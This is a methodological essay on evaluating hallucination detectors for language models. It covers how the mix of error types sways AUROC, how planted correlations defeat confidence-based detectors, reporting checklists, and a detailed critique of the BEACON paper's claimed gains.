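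If the correct answers stay the same, the overall AUROC is a weighted average:

overall AUROC = (Ghost share) × (AUROC on Ghosts) + (Flickering share) × (AUROC on Flickering errors)

Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.50 on Ghosts and 0.90 on Flickering errors. If 75% of a model's hallucinations are Ghosts, the overall AUROC is 0.75 × 0.50 + 0.25 × 0.90 = 0.60. If only 25% are Ghosts, it is 0.80, even though the detector's AUROC on each kind of error is the same.

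Their results for TriviaQA are close to this example. The detector measures disagreement among the three answers. LLaDA and Dream are diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in masked parts over many steps. The last column is calculated from the formula.

| Answering model | Ghost share | AUROC on Ghosts | AUROC on Flickering errors | Overall AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | 77.4% | 0.506 | 0.963 | 0.609 |
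| Dream 7B | 30.3% | 0.511 | 0.881 | 0.769 |

The overall score is 0.160 higher on Dream, although the detector does no better on Ghosts and worse on Flickering errors. With LLaDA's mix of errors, Dream's overall score would be only 0.595. If an older paper had tested a disagreement detector on LLaDA and a newer paper a slightly different one on Dream, the newer detector would look like a large advance.

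The difference between the two kinds of error follows partly from their definitions. Ghosts are errors on which the answers agree, so a detector that relies on disagreement will miss them. Darshan and colleagues acknowledge this, and they repeated the analysis with two other measures, variation in wording and variation in meaning across the full responses. Flickering errors were still easier to detect in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, by 0.13 to 0.29 for wording and 0.08 to 0.26 for meaning. These measures still depend on variation between answers. A stricter test on the two diffusion models used only information from generating a single answer. The gap was smaller but clear on all three datasets for LLaDA, and significant on only one of three for Dream.

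The error shares also depend on how researchers decide that two answers agree. With a stricter rule, LLaDA's Ghost share on TriviaQA fell from 77.4% to 43.8%. A correction for the mix of errors must therefore use the same rule for every model.

Combining several models' answers in one test set can raise AUROC because knowing which model wrote an answer is enough, alone, to help a detector predict the label. In the RAGTruth results from *Grounding Probes*, the share of hallucinated answers ranged from 9.3% to 55.8% across six models. The AUROC for all six together was 0.028 higher than the average of their separate scores.

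### Planted correlations

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, changed the answering model's training data and kept the detectors the same. They invented 20,000 people with attributes such as a birthplace and an employer, and trained small language models from scratch on descriptions of half of them. To vary the strength of a false clue, they let a person's surname determine the attribute with probability ρ and chose the attribute at random otherwise.

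The detection test used questions about the birthplaces of 2,000 people from the training data and 2,000 new people made by changing the middle names. The training data doesn't contain the new people's birthplaces, so any answer about them counts as a hallucination. Some detectors did well when ρ was 0, but most did badly when it reached 0.9, including detectors based on token probabilities and linear probes on activations.

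Confidence stops being useful when ρ is high. Suppose there are 100 possible cities. With ρ at 0, the best a model can do for an unknown person is to give each city a probability of 0.01, far below the near-certainty it can have about a memorized birthplace. With ρ at 0.9, the surname's city gets 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.901. The model is then almost as confident about unknown people as about those whose birthplaces it has memorized, and a little noise is enough to mix up the two groups. Wang and colleagues prove, for a simplified kind of model, that it becomes confident about unseen cases wherever a strong correlation holds, so a fixed confidence threshold can't flag those answers.

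Further training of an existing model, SmolLM2 1.7B, on the invented people produced the same failure. The failure also weakened training that teaches a model to say "I don't know". As ρ rose, the models refused fewer questions about unfamiliar people and more about familiar ones. Models of up to about a billion parameters did no better.

For real models, the researchers measured how often the names in a SimpleQA question and in the model's answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles. Detectors did worse as this overlap increased, and most were barely above chance in the highest fifth of the range. This result is less conclusive because questions with high overlap may differ in other ways, such as difficulty. The planted correlations are better evidence of a cause because the researchers set their strength.

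A gain measured on a model that guesses with low confidence may therefore disappear on one that relies on strong associations. The study compares levels of correlation rather than old and new methods, so it doesn't establish which published gains would disappear. If a new detector kept its score as the correlation ρ increased while the scores of older detectors fell, that would be strong evidence that its design is better.

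### Equal training on the test task

Changing the dataset makes the test unfamiliar to every method. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) instead proposes making every model familiar with the task, by fine-tuning them all on the same task-related examples before comparing them. Developers increasingly train language models on material that resembles popular benchmarks. Models with more of this training look more capable, though it isn't cheating, since the material may not include the test questions. When all models were fine-tuned on the same examples, much of the advantage of newer models over older ones disappeared on two benchmarks of knowledge and mathematics.

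*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) supports the proposal and makes it more practical, because its version uses reinforcement learning and needs no separate training data. Before this training, models ranked differently on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MathQA. Afterwards, the rankings agreed much more closely. The researchers also checked the method on held-out questions to see whether it had overfitted to the test. The closer agreement suggests that unequal practice had distorted the rankings, but it doesn't prove that the new order is right, because the extra training could make both tests measure the same narrow skill.

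Neither paper's argument is specific to hallucination, but both apply to it. An evaluator could give two models trained to hallucinate less the same extra training on questions about common misconceptions before comparing them on TruthfulQA. If the model that scored higher before this training no longer does, its lead probably came from earlier training on similar questions. A user who will run the models as released may still care more about the scores before the extra training.

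### Whether one dataset is enough

Some researchers hold that a gain on only one dataset should not be credited to the method. They argue that a method is a general procedure, so if it beats its competitor only on HaluEval, the cause is probably something in HaluEval. The failures on new data reported in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* support this position.

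Others reply that a detector built for one domain only needs to work in that domain. A hospital that checks summaries of its own records can label some of those summaries, and it doesn't need a detector that also handles film trivia. The same paper also supports this view, since it advises researchers to target narrower kinds of hallucination.

The second position is reasonable, but results on one benchmark may not hold across its whole domain. A random split of one dataset puts answers from the same model and the same period into both the training and test sets. The hospital needs a detector that still works on next year's records and after a change of model. A claim about one domain therefore needs a test on new material from that domain.

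Transfer also doesn't settle where a gain comes from. More training data can improve scores on every dataset, so a gain can transfer without coming from the method. A design made for medical records can beat an older one in a matched comparison and still fail elsewhere, and its gain there is real. The evidence decides how broad the claim can be:

| Evidence that the new method leads in a matched comparison | Wording it supports |
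|---|---|
| One dataset and one answering model | "Better on this dataset with this model" |
| Several datasets, retrained on each | "Better on these kinds of data when local labels are available" |
| Datasets left out of training | "Better on these datasets without local labels" |
| Several answering models, retrained on each | "Better across these models" |
| Text from models left out of training | "A trained detector that also works on these models' text" |
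| Each kind of error scored separately | "Better at detecting this kind of error" |

*TriLens*'s results support the third wording for its four benchmarks. DRIFT's tie with SAPLMA on HaluBench doesn't support the fourth.

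## What a paper should report

Readers can judge whether a claimed gain fits the evidence only if the authors describe how they obtained both scores. Three checklists set out what authors should disclose. NeurIPS (2026), a large machine-learning conference, requires one with every submission. ACL Rolling Review, which organizes peer review for the main language-processing conferences, has another. The third, *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023), has 32 items for scientists who use machine learning.

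| | NeurIPS | ACL Rolling Review | Kapoor and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error bars | What variation they cover and how authors calculated them | Error bars, and whether a score is a maximum, a mean or a single run | Uncertainty estimates and how authors calculated them |
| Baselines | Scripts to reproduce their results | No item | A justification that they are appropriate |
| Tuning | Settings and how authors chose them | The search, including unsuccessful trials, and the data used for it | Tuning details and how authors selected the final model |
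| Data | Training and test splits | Number of examples in each split | Sources, labels and checks for leaks between training and test data |
| Computation | Cost of each run and of the whole project | Model size and total cost of all experiments | Hardware, software and running time |

Only REFORMS asks authors to justify their choice of baselines. In its guidelines, Kapoor and colleagues also ask how authors trained and tuned the baselines, and warn that a baseline may be weak if authors selected it by a different procedure from their own model. But most papers on hallucination detection fall outside the scope of REFORMS. It is meant for studies that use a model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim, such as one about how predictable children's life outcomes are. Kapoor and colleagues exclude research that develops new machine-learning methods, although they expect parts of the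 checklist to be useful there.

The two conference checklists mainly require disclosure. NeurIPS rejects papers that lack the checklist, but authors may answer "No" to a question if they give a reason. One reason it lists as acceptable is that error bars would take too much computation. ACL Rolling Review has a similar policy, and rejects submissions without review if they systematically omit both the relevant section numbers and a justification.

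### How often authors comply

Reporting seems to have improved after conferences introduced checklists. According to Kapoor and colleagues, about half of the papers submitted to NeurIPS 2018 included the code and data needed to reproduce their results. The next year, NeurIPS added a checklist that recommended including them, and the share rose above 75%. In *Reproducibility in NLP*, Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023) analysed 10,405 responses to a checklist for language-processing conferences. Papers reported more about tuning, validation scores and summary statistics after the checklist was introduced, but only 46% of submissions claimed to release their code. Both comparisons are between earlier and later papers, so other changes in the field may explain part of the improvement.

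A "Yes" on a form is also weak evidence of good practice. Magnusson and colleagues found that acceptance rates rose with the number of "Yes" answers. Better papers may have more to report, but the pattern also gives authors a reason to answer "Yes" too readily. In 2024, NeurIPS tested a language model that commented on authors' checklist answers. Authors submitted 40 papers to it twice, and changed at least one answer on 22 of them between submissions. Authors may change an answer because they added a missing detail to the paper, but they can do so without running a new experiment.

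Disclosing that error bars are missing does not supply the evidence they would provide. *SHARP* (2025), which proposes a way to generate reasoning problems for training language models, answers "No" to the question about error bars. Its explanation only confirms that the main results have no error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests.

These compliance figures cover machine learning or language processing as a whole, so the rate for hallucination papers could be higher or lower.

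### What the checklists leave out

None of the three checklists names these controls for hallucination benchmarks:

- How often the labelling rule agrees with people on a random sample of answers, and whether the detectors' ranking survives a second rule. REFORMS asks how authors obtained their labels, and ACL Rolling Review asks for the full instructions given to human annotators, but neither has an item for a judge model's prompt.
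- The score of a classifier trained on surface features alone, such as length and wording, with the same labels as the new detector.
- Who or what wrote the correct answers and the hallucinated ones.
- How many labelled examples and model calls each competing detector used.
- How the score treats refusals and, for a model trained to hallucinate less, how often it refused before and after training.
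- The score on each dataset separately, along with the score that a detector would get from knowing only which dataset or model an answer came from.

Some general checklist items come close to requiring these controls. For example, REFORMS asks authors to justify every input to their model, which should lead a careful team to think about length. But a team could answer "Yes" to every question on the NeurIPS and ACL checklists and still omit all six controls.

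### Evidence for four kinds of claim

The evidence a paper should report depends on its claim. Each row below also requires the evidence in the rows above it, except that the fourth claim doesn't require the evidence for the third.

| Claim | Least evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| "Our system scores higher" | Both systems' scores on the same answers and checked labels, with an interval for the difference |
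| "Our method is better on equal data" | The old method rerun with the same labels, base model, model calls and tuning effort, over several training runs |
| "This component causes the gain" | The system retuned without the component, or with an equally large placebo, and all combinations if the parts may overlap |
| "The gain holds in general" | The equal-data lead repeated on several answering models and on datasets left out of training |

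A paper that treats any of these scores as evidence of hallucination detection also needs to report the surface-feature classifier's score. Without it, the paper can't rule out that the higher-scoring system is only better at recognizing long answers.

### The evidence for BEACON

*BEACON* (Bera, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a mean AUROC of 0.812 over five seeds for its hallucination detector, with a standard deviation of 0.010. Semantic entropy alone scores 0.595. The detector runs Mistral 7B about 29 times per question. It asks for an ordinary answer, 25 randomly sampled answers and one with written reasoning, then has the model rephrase the question and answer it again. It computes 31 features from the results, including semantic entropy and the similarity between the ordinary answer and the reasoned one. A set of decision trees, trained on labelled answers, combines the features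 into one score.

Bera and colleagues report several things well. They list the score for every seed, and each seed changes which answers are used for training and testing. They describe their 100-trial search for settings and give the chosen values. All the detectors in the main comparison score the same test answers. They also publish near-chance results on two of their seven datasets, and acknowledge that their labels are noisy and that they tested only one answering model.

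Some of BEACON's headline numbers come from different classifiers or runs, though. The reported gain of 0.230 is the difference between the baseline and the best run of another classifier, which scored 0.825. With BEACON's own mean, the gain is 0.217. The 95% interval printed beside the mean, 0.763 to 0.825, is for the lowest-scoring seed, which scored 0.794. The abstract describes a detector that needs only text, but the 31 features include token probabilities, and the paper gives no score for the version with 15 text-only features.

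#### Labels and model calls

Bera and colleagues call BEACON's test against single-feature baselines the "strictest possible comparison" because it uses the raw scores, but BEACON learned from about 5,300 labelled answers, while the baselines, including semantic entropy, used none. For example, cluster entropy, another of BEACON's features, has an AUROC of 0.281 alone. A few labels would be enough to show that its score should be reversed, which would raise its AUROC to 0.719 and reduce BEACON's lead over the best baseline from 0.217 to 0.093.

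A neural network and three other tree-based classifiers used the same labels and the same 31 features, so comparing them shows which classifier works best on those features, not whether the features are better than semantic entropy. One baseline combines five features, but the paper doesn't state whether it was trained.

BEACON also used more model calls than semantic entropy, which Bera and colleagues compute from 5 or 20 samples. The extra calls probably explain little of the gain. In a separate test, a version with four features and a stated five calls scored 0.780, compared with 0.789 for the full system. (The true number of calls may be higher, because one of the four features seems to be an entropy over 20 samples.)

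This test also weakens the paper's main conclusion, that combining many kinds of signal is essential, because the other 27 features add only 0.009. The four remaining features are two versions of semantic entropy and two measures based on answer similarity, so they apparently all capture much the same thing.

#### What knowing the dataset is worth

No baseline uses answer length or wording, even though variation in length is one of BEACON's features. A more serious omission is a baseline that knows only which dataset a question comes from. The share of answers labelled as hallucinated ranges from 27% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, to 85% on MuSiQue, whose questions need several steps of reasoning. A detector could give every answer its dataset's hallucination rate as a score. From the rates in the paper, its AUROC would be about 0.78, without reading a single answer. (The figure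 is approximate, partly because the dataset sizes in the paper add up to 6,017 answers and not the stated 7,617.)

By the same calculation, only about 11% of the pairs of one hallucinated and one correct answer in the pooled data come from the same dataset. In the other 89%, a detector can do well by recognizing which answer comes from the dataset with more hallucinations. When Bera and colleagues trained and tested BEACON on one dataset at a time, its AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.75 and averaged 0.63. The pooled detector may do somewhat better within each dataset because it had more training examples, but the paper doesn't report those scores.

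BEACON's input doesn't include the dataset's name, and Bera and colleagues rescale each feature separately within each dataset, which removes differences in average and spread. But the rescaling itself may reveal the dataset. An entropy computed only from how five sampled answers fall into groups can take just seven values. Suppose its mean is 0.4 in one dataset and 0.9 in another, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.6. An entropy of 0 then becomes −0.8 in the first dataset and −1.5 in the second. If −1.5 never occurs in the first, a decision tree can use that value to identify the second.

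This would explain why cluster entropy is the most important feature in the trained system, and why decision trees beat the neural network by 0.15, since trees are good at isolating particular values. But the paper does not test this hypothesis. Training a classifier to predict the dataset from the 31 features would show how much they reveal about it.

Four more experiments would settle most of the remaining questions, and all could reuse the stored features:

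1. Score the pooled detector on each dataset separately.
2. Train the same decision trees on semantic entropy alone, with the same labels and rescaling.
3. Train them on answer length alone.
4. Leave each dataset out of training in turn and test on it.

The labels also need to be checked against human judgements, which nobody did. An answer is labelled correct if its embedding has a cosine similarity of at least 0.85 with that of a reference answer. Santilli and colleagues found that embedding rules did little better than word overlap.

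BEACON's evidence therefore supports a narrow form of the first claim in the table, that with these labels the trained system scores higher than the listed baselines on Mistral 7B's answers to seven pooled datasets. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because even the lower end of the interval, 0.763, is above the score for reversed cluster entropy. The evidence doesn't show that the method is better on equal data or that combining the signals causes the gain. It also doesn't support the term "cross-model" in the title, since Bera and colleagues leave tests on other models to future work.

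### The cost of better evidence

Researchers with small budgets can object that such requirements favour well-funded groups, because repeated runs, large models and human labels all cost money. If reviewers treat every missing control as a fault, a university team may struggle to publish an idea that a company could test quickly. The link between "Yes" answers and acceptance makes this a reasonable concern, although it doesn't prove that the answers affected reviewers' decisions.

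BEACON shows that the objection doesn't apply to every control. Its missing experiments can reuse its stored features, so they need no new answers from a language model, and small decision trees train quickly on an ordinary computer. The objection is stronger for controls that need human labels, and strongest for methods that retrain a large language model.

Sharing answers and activations can reduce the computation needed. Li and colleagues released the code and datasets for their comparison of 16 detectors. They also found that collecting the evidence a detector needs, such as sampled answers, often takes up most of the running time. If one group stores and shares that material, others can skip this step. Storage isn't a serious obstacle for probes that read one token per answer. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the last token's activations at all 32 layers take up about 0.26 megabytes,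 so 10,000 answers need 2.6 gigabytes. Keeping every token of 100-token answers would take 100 times as much.

Stored outputs also let other researchers check the scoring. *Rollout Cards* (2026), which proposes a reporting standard for research on AI agents, regrades outputs that other teams had released and reports how the scores and rankings changed. But a labelling error in a shared collection affects every paper that uses it, and teams that keep testing on the same answers will eventually tune their detectors to them. Stored activations also become less relevant as newer models replace the one that produced them.

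Smaller factorial designs can save runs too. In the earlier invented example with eight combinations of method, data and model, four are enough for a rough division of the gain: the new method alone (0.72), the new data alone (0.78), the new model alone (0.75) and all three together (0.85). The estimated effect of the method is

[(0.72 + 0.85) − (0.78 + 0.75)] / 2 = 0.02

The same calculation gives 0.08 for the data and 0.05 for the model. Running all eight combinations gave 0.017 for the method, 0.087 for the data and 0.047 for the model. The shortcut assumes that interactions are small, because its four runs can't separate the method's effect from an interaction between the data and the model. A team could run all eight combinations on a small model family and only the most informative ones on a large one.

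Making a narrower claim requires the fewest resources. A team with the resources to test only one answering model and two datasets can still make a useful matched comparison, as long as the title and abstract describe it as one. Reviewers would have to accept such papers, and they may prefer broader claims. The NeurIPS checklist already supports treating these papers fairly. Under it, authors are asked to match their claims to their results, and reviewers are instructed not to penalize honesty about limitations. Bera and colleagues could have matched their claims to their results without further experiments by removing "cross-model" from the title and describing the gain as one over untrained baselines.
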